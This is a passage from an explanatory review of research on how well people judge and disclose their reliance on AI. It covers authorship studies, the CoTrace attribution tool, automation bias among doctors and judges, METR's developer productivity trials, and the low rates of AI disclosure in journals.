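Confidence fell by at least two points for 83 people and stayed level for 171. The people who lost confidence wrote essays that overlapped more with the AI's text by both measures, and they felt less like the authors. On average, then, people's sense of authorship was lower where the overlap was higher, as it should be.

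*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a pilot study of 24 students, with only eight in each group. Students with unlimited access to a chatbot wrote essays closer to its output than those limited to three prompts, and fewer of them would have submitted the essay as independent work (two of eight, compared with five of eight).

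Neither study shows that individuals judged their own share correctly. Park and colleagues grouped people by their change in confidence, and did not report whether each person's overlap matched that person's sense of authorship. An invented example with four writers shows why this matters:

| Writer | Confidence | Overlap with the AI's text | Sense of authorship (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stable | 10% | 5 |
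| B | Stable | 30% | 7 |
| C | Fell | 40% | 3 |
| D | Fell | 60% | 5 |

The group averages look like those in the real study. Overlap averages 20% among writers with stable confidence and 50% among those who lost confidence, while the sense of authorship averages 6 in the first group and 4 in the second. But B copied more than A and feels more like an author, as does D compared with C. Across all four writers, the correlation between overlap and authorship is only about −0.2.

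Losing confidence in their ability might also make people feel less like authors, even if they haven't noticed how much they copied.

The overlap score is also imperfect, because it measures the share of the AI's text that reached the essay, not the share of the essay that came from the AI. Someone who requests three very different drafts and pastes in one would score about a third, even though the AI wrote the whole essay, while someone who uses the only paragraph they requested would score 100%, even if they wrote everything else. The log also missed any AI that participants used outside the platform.

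Participants had more help than most people who sign attestations get. Just before the authorship question, they reviewed a timeline of their exchanges with the AI and explained each of their confidence ratings.

Software can also affect how much people feel they own a text. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant, logged the share of characters they typed themselves, and asked them separately about ownership and control. Based on qualitative observations, the researchers conclude that these feelings depended more on what the interface let people do than on how well they understood the system. If so, adding a box for instructions to the AI could make people feel more like the author of a letter even if they typed no more of it.

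### Tracing requirements through a conversation

Suppose a student types every word of an essay, but the AI proposed its thesis. A measure of copied text would miss the AI's part. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a tool called CoTrace for cases like this. It uses language models to analyse a chat log in four steps:

1. It splits each message into single actions, such as asking for a plan or suggesting a restaurant. It labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither, and links it to an intended outcome, such as an itinerary.
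2. It breaks each outcome into requirements, which are conditions that a reader could mark as met or unmet, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". It tracks who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It looks for the actions that influenced each requirement. Proposing the rest stop is a direct influence. Mentioning that one's parents tire easily is an indirect influence, because it gives the other party a reason to propose a rest stop.
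4. It scores direct influences 4 or 5 and indirect ones 1 to 3, then adds up the scores separately for each party and for shaping and executing.

If a user mentions the tired parents (3 points) and the AI then proposes the rest stop (5 points), and CoTrace labels both actions as shaping, the AI gets 5/8 of the credit for shaping that requirement and the user gets 3/8.

Kim and colleagues applied the tool to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, humans did 75–89% of the shaping and the AI did 96–99% of the executing. The AI rarely set the overall aim but supplied many of the details. It created about 33% of the requirements in writing tasks and 47% in data analysis tasks.

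Even when users created a requirement themselves, the AI had sometimes prompted it. The researchers examined 30 user-created requirements that showed the AI's indirect influence, and 18 of them followed something the AI had provided, such as a draft in which the user noticed a gap. A user who says "I decided what went into this" may therefore be right about the aim but partly wrong about the details.

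CoTrace counts only goals and requirements that someone states in the conversation. In simulations where language models played both user and assistant, the assistant contributed directly to 42.9% of requirements when it had to send a message before each action, but only 24.5% when it could act without one. The messages probably prompted more discussion of goals, but CoTrace would also leave out any decision an AI agent made silently, such as choosing one data source over another.

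### Ten people see their own logs analysed

Kim and colleagues also tested whether CoTrace's analysis changed people's views of their own work. Ten students who used AI at least once a week worked with a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents. They reviewed the conversation and rated from 1 to 5 how much they and the chatbot had contributed to shaping and executing the goal. They then explored CoTrace's analysis of it and gave new ratings.

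| Contribution rated | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own executing | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot's executing | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own shaping | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot's shaping | −0.4 | 1.6 |

A fall of 1.8 points is almost half the scale's range. The two figures for "own executing" are the same size, so nobody raised that rating. Ratings of shaping moved in both directions, and the changes largely cancelled out. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the fall, since participants had the conversation in front of them before they gave their first ratings.

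Nine of the ten participants said the tool helped them notice something new. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Kim and colleagues conclude that people systematically misjudge their part in AI-assisted work.

The wording of the survey suggests another explanation. It gave "determining where to go or not to go" as an example of executing the goal, whereas in CoTrace executing means producing the output, for instance by searching or drafting. A participant who chose three restaurants from the chatbot's list of ten could accurately claim a large part in determining where to go. After seeing the analysis, the same person could just as accurately lower the rating because the chatbot had produced the itinerary. One participant raised a similar objection, that the tool "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items".

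The new ratings may also reflect anchoring, the tendency to move towards a number one has just seen, because CoTrace showed participants its contribution scores. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite participants' comments to argue that people also considered the reasons behind the scores. A comparison group shown false scores would have helped to settle the question. If that group had moved just as far towards the false scores, the change in ratings would be evidence that participants deferred to the display, not that their earlier ratings were mistaken.

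With only ten participants, one person who dropped from 5 to 1 would account for 0.4 of the 1.8 points. All were frequent AI users doing a familiar task, so a lawyer drafting a contract might respond quite differently.

### An AI as the judge

The first ratings are errors only if CoTrace's analysis, which comes mainly from GPT-5.2, is correct. One of the researchers checked samples of the output by hand and judged more than 90% of the extracted goals, requirements and influences valid. That check covered only the extracted items, so it doesn't measure how many requirements the tool missed.

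In six of the nine errors in the influence labels, the judge credited the wrong party. In some cases, the user had stated a broad goal and the AI had worked out the specific requirement, but the judge gave the user the main credit. If such errors are common, CoTrace overstates the human's role.

To test the effect of errors, Kim and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels at random, which changed the AI's overall share of shaping by only 0.7 percentage points. This supports their conclusions about the 638 conversations as a whole, but offers less reassurance that the labels aren't consistently biased towards users or that the score for one person's log is accurate.

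CoTrace scores also depend on which model is the judge. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, attributed 77% of requirements to the AI, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was closer to GPT-5.2. Given the same goals and requirements to label, it ranked conversations by the user's share of shaping in a similar order (correlation 0.84), though the shares themselves may have differed. A journal that checked an author's declaration against a CoTrace score would be comparing the author's estimate with a model's.

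### One letter, three different shares

Even with better judges, deciding what to count would still be a problem. Suppose a doctor wants an insurer to pay for an MRI scan of a patient's back. She pastes her notes into a chatbot and asks for a letter. The draft gives three grounds for the scan: failed physiotherapy, pain spreading down the leg and a risk of permanent nerve damage. It also marks the request as urgent. The doctor tells the chatbot to remove the point about nerve damage, which her notes don't support, and types a 20-word sentence about weakness in the patient's left foot. She leaves the rest unchanged and signs the 200-word letter.

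| What one counts | The doctor's share |
|---|---|
| Words | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Ideas (grounds for the scan) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Decisions (requesting an MRI, removing a ground, adding a ground, marking the letter urgent) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The doctor could sincerely put her share at 10%, a third or three-quarters. If keeping each of the chatbot's two remaining grounds also counts as a decision, her share of decisions rises to five out of six. She could accurately say "This is mostly my own work" about the decisions, but not about the words. The insurer may most need to know whether a doctor had judged the case to be urgent, and it couldn't learn that from any of these figures.

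People seem to use different standards to judge their contribution. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), 20 people edited images with an AI. Fourteen rated their contribution lower when the AI suggested the edits than when they initiated the edits themselves, four rated it higher, and two gave the same rating. One participant added yellow boots after seeing the AI's yellow dress but still considered the boots their own decision.

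The order of work can also affect how people describe their role. *PeerPen* (2026) describes people who used AI to write mental health support messages. Those who first wrote what they wanted to say and then had the AI revise it often described the work as collaborative, and one put it at about "50–50". Two people who started from a response that was mostly the AI's described their role as closer to proofreading. People could therefore declare very different roles in writing messages with the same proportion of AI text.

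Separate questions would remove some of this ambiguity. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) asked people to rate how much they and the AI each contributed to a text's core ideas, structure and wording. It then averaged each person's ratings into one score for self and one for AI, which would hide the differences in the doctor's letter.

The same choice arises with automatic measures. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with a chatbot and scored how closely each submission matched one of the chatbot's responses word for word. The average score was above 0.95 out of 1, whether or not the writers had been told to expect an AI detector. As Tabach points out, someone who submits the chatbot's first draft gets the same score as someone who spends ten minutes directing revisions and then submits the result.

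Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, used a broader measure for audio description, the spoken narration that makes videos accessible to blind people. They counted changes to timing, playback and voice as well as text. They also note that the number of words changed is a poor guide to effort, because a small edit can require a lot of judgement and a large one very little.

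*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that even a full record of who did what doesn't settle how much AI involvement is acceptable. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review the chat logs behind two pieces of coursework, first without CoTrace and then with it. The students described the AI use in broadly similar terms. For one piece, though, one student gave a score of 0 and the other gave 100, and neither changed their score after seeing CoTrace's analysis.

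## Experiments with professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers with little at stake. Doctors, judges and programmers know their subjects better and have more to lose, so they might catch more of an AI's mistakes and describe their own part in a decision more accurately. Researchers have tested the first possibility far more often than the second.

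A professional's decision can be wrong even though their account of their role in it is accurate, and vice versa. A doctor who compares an AI's diagnosis with the patient's blood results and still accepts a wrong diagnosis can truthfully say "I reviewed this". A trial that only counts errors can't show that such a statement is false. To show that, researchers need the professional's own account and something independent to compare it with.

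### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions alongside ordinary reference material, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

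Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% for doctors with error-free suggestions and 73.3% for the others. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. Both groups had sound suggestions for three of the six cases, so the gap of about 14 points in first-choice diagnoses presumably arose in the other three, where it would have been about 29 points.

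Automation bias is only part of that gap. The comparison group had correct suggestions, so even a doctor who rejected every planted error would have had less help than that group. A third group with no AI would have made it possible to measure the harm of bad advice separately from the loss of good advice.

Both of the trial's outcomes are accuracy scores, and neither uses the doctors' accounts of what they checked. A doctor who followed a planted error might still have accurately said, "ChatGPT suggested it and I agreed." The trial is good evidence that doctors can still follow an AI's errors after a 20-hour course, but it didn't test whether they would misreport how they worked.

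Experience offers some protection. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the more recent *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms. For example, it marked a harmless widening at the base of a small artery as an aneurysm (a bulge in the vessel wall).

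| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right / AI wrong | False-alarm brain scans rated normal: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% / 19.8% | 63.3% / 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% / 24.8% | 60.0% / 46.7% |
| A lot | 82.3% / 45.5% | 63.3% / 63.3% |

The most experienced readers of brain scans were apparently unaffected, but each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. With mammograms, when the AI was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. These figures measure how much the AI changed the readers' ratings, but not whether a radiologist who had followed a false alarm would have known it. We therefore can't tell from them whether experts also describe their own reliance on the AI more accurately.

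### Checking a source and getting it wrong

Some AI tools attach sources to their answers so that professionals can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this practice with 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training.

Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with extracts from the guidelines or textbook it had cited. They rated whether each extract contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers had not planted CORA's mistakes, and the invitation did not warn the doctors to expect any.

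CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. In those cases, the doctor's final answer depended heavily on how the doctor judged the sources.

| Doctor's verdict on the extracts | Cases | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| None supports it | 25 | 23 (92%) |

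This verdict is the closest measure in these medical trials to a signed statement of review. The software required doctors to rate every extract before continuing, so they had at least clicked on a judgement about each one. In 23 cases the doctor reported finding support for a wrong answer, though Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported it. An extract could be about the right disease or drug without settling the question. In those cases, a doctor who signed "I checked the sources and they support this" would have honestly reported checking the sources but been mistaken that they supported the answer.

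Such a statement matters most when the doctor and the AI disagree. In 219 cases they disagreed at first and one of them was right, and CORA was right in 171 of these (78%). CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases (84%) in which the doctor judged that at least one extract supported it, and in 50 of the other 75 (67%). Hearing that a doctor had checked the sources and found support should therefore raise one's confidence in the AI's answer by only about six percentage points. Hearing that none of the sources supported it should lower one's confidence by about 11.

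The sources may not be what changed the doctors' minds. The doctors rated the extracts after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read the extracts more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the quality of the sources experimentally. With 23 cases, the true figure behind the 35% could plausibly be anything from 17% to 53%. The doctors were also working quickly. The researchers estimated 20 to 30 minutes for the whole session, or less than two minutes per question.

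Doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. By the paper's figures, 17 of those changes followed a wrong answer from CORA. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the doctor's original, right answer. An investigator who knew only that a doctor had changed from right to wrong after consulting an AI would have blamed the AI for all 23.

Chanda and colleagues did not ask the doctors how much they had relied on CORA. The doctors would have been well placed to answer, because they had given their own answers before seeing the AI's, as had the investors who ranked drug companies.

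### Stopping a dangerous dose

Doctors did much better when the setting was more realistic and the AI's errors were more obvious. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran et al., 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommended doses, and chose again. For two of the patients, the recommendation was dangerously high or low.

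The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to administer them. The figure was 92% when it included requests for a senior colleague's opinion. The nurse's scripted attempts to talk them out of their decisions worked only 5% of the time. However, the doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of their success reflects general caution. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme and warn that this may have made them easier to reject than a real system's errors.

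Eye-tracking glasses recorded where half of the doctors looked. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but they didn't look at the patient's chart or monitor more often. Festor and colleagues infer that the doctors did not go back to the patient's data to investigate what was wrong with the recommendation.

They may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, and could compare the AI's with those from memory. Still, the finding shows that a statement of review may only loosely describe what happened. "I checked the AI's recommendation against the chart" would suggest to most readers that the doctor looked at the recommendation and then at the chart. Many of these doctors seem to have read the chart first and then relied on memory, which was enough to catch a wildly wrong dose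 but might not be enough to catch a slightly wrong one.

The researchers also measured influence by dividing the change in a doctor's dose by the difference between the doctor's first dose and the AI's. If a doctor planned 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommended 500 and the doctor settled on 140, the influence would be 40/400, or 0.1. They found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe recommendations. The study had too few doctors to prove that both kinds influenced them equally, but the result leaves open the possibility that some doctors who would have stopped an unsafe dose had still adjusted their own dose towards it. Such a doctor would be wrong to say that the AI didn't affect their decision, even though they could truthfully say they had overruled it.

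### What doctors said about the AI's usefulness

A few studies compared doctors' opinions of an AI with their behaviour. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe the same two drugs for 16 patients described on a computer. For each patient, doctors saw either no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with an explanation listing the data that most influenced it.

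When doctors saw the AI's suggestion, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors without advice. When they also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation added no influence on average. The doctors later rated how useful they found the explanations, and these ratings did not correlate with how close their doses were to the AI's. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may not be a valid way to assess explanations.

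That conclusion is reasonable for people who design explanations, but it is weaker evidence about whether doctors can report their own reliance. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it reveals a bad reason for the suggestion, and so reject the suggestion. Some participants complained that the data the AI had picked out made no physiological sense. Closeness to the AI's dose is also an imperfect measure of influence, because some doctors would have chosen that dose anyway. And if the explanations had little influence on anyone, there was little influence for the ratings to reflect.

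A doctor's lack of enthusiasm for AI is evidently a poor guide to whether it influences them. The tool's suggestions had just shifted the group's prescriptions, but on a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55 on average and senior doctors rated theirs at 2.16.

In the same team's *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 doctors in the simulated ward rated four kinds of explanation. Their ratings did not correlate with how often they had looked at each one, but the sample was small enough to miss a real relationship. Looking is also an ambiguous measure, since a graph takes less time to read than a paragraph, and people may look longest at what confuses them. Still, gaze can show whether a reader went back to the original image when the AI's output needed checking. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That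 Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that ratings of trust or usefulness do not show this.

In another study, clinicians' opinions of an AI's explanations matched the effect on their accuracy well. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each of them assessed 65 images alone, 65 with an AI's estimate, and 65 with an estimate and an explanation. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the estimate, and 14.3 with the explanation added. The últimate improvement was not statistically significant, and some people's estimates got worse with explanations. The people who called the explanations helpful were mostly those whose error had fallen when they received them (a correlation of −0.74 between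 helpfulness and the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that participants knew when the explanations were helping them.

If it holds up, a correlation that strong would mean that about three in four people correctly judged whether they were in the half of the group that benefited more. But with only ten people, the true correlation could be as weak as about −0.2 or as strong as −0.9, which would mean that between 56% and 88% judged correctly. The researchers also tested many other possible predictors of who would benefit, which makes it more likely that a strong correlation appeared by chance.

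The two teams' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams made different comparisons. Nicolson and colleagues compared how helpful clinicians found the explanations with how much their performance improved, while Nagendran and colleagues compared how useful clinicians found the explanations with how closely they followed the AI's advice. An explanation that helps a good clinician reject bad advice would strengthen the first correlation and weaken the second.

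Neither team asked how far the AI determined a particular decision, which is what an attestation would have to state. Nicolson's participants would have needed to give quite different answers. Three of them could all have signed "estimated with AI assistance", although two agreed with the AI on every image when its estimate was available and the other agreed with it on only about a third.

When doctors describe their reliance on AI in their own words, they tend to shift from talking about its influence to talking about their responsibility. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany. One said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer and added, "I make the decision." That is true of any doctor with the final say, including one who always agrees with the AI. Most of the trainees agreed that responsibility stayed with the doctor.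 Three admitted to a case in which they were at risk of being strongly influenced by the AI, and some thought that younger or less experienced doctors were more susceptible. The study has no record of what the trainees did with the AI's answers.

### Real patients and real courts

The doctors in these experiments knew that nobody would suffer if they were wrong. They might check more carefully when a patient could be harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

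*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports somewhat encouraging results from a randomised trial in real care. The researchers tried to train a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors whose consultations involved the chatbot, PreA, from notes by doctors whose consultations did not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two sets of notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the AI's content.

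The result is evidence against wholesale copying, which would probably have left a recognisable style. It is weaker evidence against influence, since the chatbot may usually have suggested what the doctor would have concluded anyway. Occasional errors copied by a few doctors would also be hard to detect in a comparison of whole groups. The doctors didn't describe the chatbot's role in their notes, so the trial can't show whether they would have described it correctly.

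*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment in law, in which 1,559 Pakistani trial judges were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on the country's statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The first group used JudgeGPT about four times as much as the second. In districts with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year, and the rate of appeals fell slightly.

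A classifier also flagged more text as AI-generated in the opinions of judges with access to the assistant. Chat logs showed that these judges mainly used it for legal research and help with writing. Training steered them away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify, and towards tasks such as improving their own text.

Mehmood and colleagues have nearly everything needed to test judges' accounts of their AI use: the chat logs, the written opinions and a survey of the judges taken about three months after the rollout. But the results they emphasise are about productivity, writing quality and attitudes, not whether judges' descriptions of their use match the logs. They also did not give judges deliberately flawed drafts. The fall in appeals is reassuring about the quality of the decisions, but it is weak evidence of how carefully judges checked the AI's text, since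 a litigant may not notice an error or may be unable to afford an appeal.

Older research gives some reason to doubt that judges could fully report an AI's influence. A study of 167 US federal magistrate judges by researchers at Cornell and Vanderbilt, cited in a Thomson Reuters article on "invisible judgments", found that the judges were susceptible to anchoring, among other biases. The study did not involve AI, but a damages figure in an AI draft or a defendant's risk score could plausibly act as an anchor, and a judge who didn't notice its effect would leave it out of the written reasons.

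Nobody seems to have directly tested whether lawyers, judges or officials know how much they rely on AI, by randomly assigning them different AI drafts or risk scores and then asking them to explain their decisions. If higher scores led to harsher decisions but the explanations rarely mentioned the scores, we would know that the stated reasons were incomplete. For now, claims about legal professionals' awareness of their reliance are mostly extrapolated from studies of doctors and volunteers.

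### Programmers who felt faster

The clearest comparison between professionals' beliefs and a measured result comes from software, although it concerns how much time AI saved rather than who wrote or checked the code. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. After completing a task with AI, the developers estimated how much time AI had saved.

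On average, the developers thought AI had cut the time tasks took by about 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. In its February update, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. Even at the bottom of that range, AI did not save time, so the developers were wrong as a group, although the average can't show which individual estimates were wrong.

The developers knew the material well, were doing real work and gave their estimates soon after finishing, so poor memory probably doesn't explain their errors. The time saved was hard to estimate because they never did the same task without AI. The claim "the AI saved me an hour", like "the judgement is mine", depends on what would have happened without the AI. A developer can say which functions the AI wrote without imagining that alternative, and so could be right about them but wrong about the time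 saved.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. In February 2026, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

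If the 18% estimate is right, a returning developer who said "AI makes me about 20% faster" would have been badly wrong in the spring and nearly right by the end of the year. Better tools alone could explain the change, without any improvement in the developer's self-knowledge. A hospital or law firm that finds its staff's statements about AI accurate should therefore be careful about assuming they will stay accurate after the software changes.

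METR's main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they might have to do them without AI. One left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks its estimates of the time AI saves are probably too low, because the tasks with the largest savings never entered the experiment.

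That argument relies partly on the developers' own sense of where AI saves time, which the first trial gave reason to doubt. They may still be able to tell which tasks benefit most, even if they overestimate every saving, but the experiment can't confirm this because nobody measured the tasks they withheld. The measured times have also become less reliable, because developers recorded their own hours and some found this difficult when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

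*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that pilot projects in real care found inconsistent time savings from AI-drafted replies to patients, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. The clinicians may have been right, since editing a polite draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes as long. Developers who found coding with AI easier may have mistaken reduced effort for reduced time, though METR's results don't establish that.

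In a survey published in May, respondents reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast (METR, 2026). They estimated that it increased the value of their work by less, a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the question. They also estimated that AI had already increased this value by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, during the period when the first trial measured a slowdown. That estimate doesn't strictly conflict with the trial's result, because the survey covered different people and value is not the same as speed.

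METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR suspects this is because the staff had in mind past findings about the gap between perceived and measured productivity. Knowing about an error may therefore change what people report, but the staff's lower answers could be either more accurate or an overcorrection. The survey didn't measure their work, so it is unclear which.

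## Usage records from real work

Researchers who run an experiment can record what participants do with an AI and then ask them about it. In ordinary work, organisations keep records for other reasons. Journals archive manuscripts, insurers track how quickly their doctors review claims, and software platforms log who approved each change. Unlike participants in most of the experiments, the people in these records have jobs and reputations at stake, but the records capture only part of what each person did.

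### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,000 papers

By January 2025, about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on authors' use of AI, and almost all of those policies required disclosure. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76, or about 0.1%, that disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but the researchers estimated that the share of AI content in that quarter was roughly 17%, about 40 times higher.

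The policies made little visible difference. AI content grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with policies, about the share expected if policies had no effect on disclosure. Some of the policies may have been too new to have an effect.

The ratio of 40 to 1 is approximate. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but a few journals collect them through the submission system or a cover letter, where readers never see them. The ratio also compares a share of content with a share of papers, so if many papers each contain a little AI text, more than 40 may have used AI for every one that disclosed it.

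### Estimating AI text in a whole literature

He and Bu's main method, maximum likelihood estimation, uses two reference collections, one written by people before ChatGPT and one generated by a language model. It finds the mixture of the two that best fits the wording of the new papers, without classifying each paper as human or AI.

Suppose that a word chatbots overuse appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI abstracts. If it appears in 3% of this year's abstracts, about 20% of them must be AI-written:

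0.20 × 11% + 0.80 × 1% = 3%

Out of 1,000 abstracts, the word would appear in 22 of the 200 written by AI and 8 of the 800 written by people. An editor who accused everyone who used the word would miss 178 AI abstracts and make false accusations over 8 human ones, even though the estimate that AI wrote 20% of the abstracts was exactly right.

Real methods combine many words, which also helps with individual papers, but a single abstract contains far less evidence than a whole literature. The estimate also depends on human writing staying the same. If people start using words they often see in chatbot prose, the method will count some of their own writing as AI text. He and Bu also warn that it may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the habits of second-language writers, for AI text.

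*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) compares attempts to detect AI in peer reviews. One study estimated the AI share of the text at 6.5–16.9% and found that detection works better across many reviews than on individual ones. In another, detectors misclassified 82.8% of AI-generated reviews as human-written.

### What a detector shows about one paper

Some commercial detectors give each text a score. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran one on 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195 of them, and only six of those (3.1%) included a disclosure that a language model was used in the writing.

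Some of the other 189 were probably false alarms. Before generative AI became popular, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles each month. If 1% of all the articles were false alarms, that would account for about 70 of the 195. The detector also flagged only six of the 15 articles that disclosed AI writing help. The other nine may have contained less than 10% AI text, the minimum the detector was set to look for. Wolfrath and colleagues searched for disclosures using the names of particular models, so they would have missed one that mentioned only "an AI writing tool".

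The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) got much cleaner results from its ten journals. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, report that its detector flagged 0.22% of the abstracts submitted before ChatGPT and 23% of those submitted in 2024. At the earlier rate, only about 26 of the 2,749 flags in 2024 would be false, or 1%. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use to the AACR, although it requires them to. (This presumably means 25% of those who had used AI.)

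That disclosure rate is still much higher than in the other two studies. The AACR requires the disclosure at submission, and a direct question may lead more people to disclose than a rule on a website. Similarly, more people credited the AI for a postcard when the form offered it as a possible author.

A flag from a detector this accurate is strong evidence that an AI processed the text, but much weaker evidence that the author lied. The AACR's detector couldn't distinguish text that an AI had generated from text that it had translated or edited. It also couldn't show which of several co-authors had used the AI, or whether the co-author who filled in the form knew about it. And the 1% is an average, so if false alarms fall mainly on people who write in a formulaic style, their risk is higher than 1%.

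### Why authors stay silent

He and Bu suggest two reasons why so few authors disclose AI use. Authors may not know the rules or be unsure how much AI use they have to report, and they may worry that editors and reviewers will doubt the originality of their work. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* emphasizes the second reason, but He and Bu inferred both without asking the authors.

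Forgetting probably explains little of the gap. An author only has to remember whether they used AI on the paper at all, which is much easier than remembering which of 40 ideas came from a chatbot. Academics also seem willing to admit using AI in surveys. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) cites a survey in which more than half of 1,600 academics said they had used AI tools while reviewing manuscripts. Ignorance is a more plausible honest error, because the author who signs the declaration may not know that a colleague in another country ran the introduction through a chatbot.

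Authors may overestimate the penalty for disclosing AI use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested how AI systems that review papers respond to different disclosures. The systems did not penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance, but some penalised them for disclosing that an AI agent had run the experiments, and all penalised them for disclosing that AI had done all the work. Human editors might react differently. Still, authors who expect a penalty have the same reason to keep quiet whether or not they are right.

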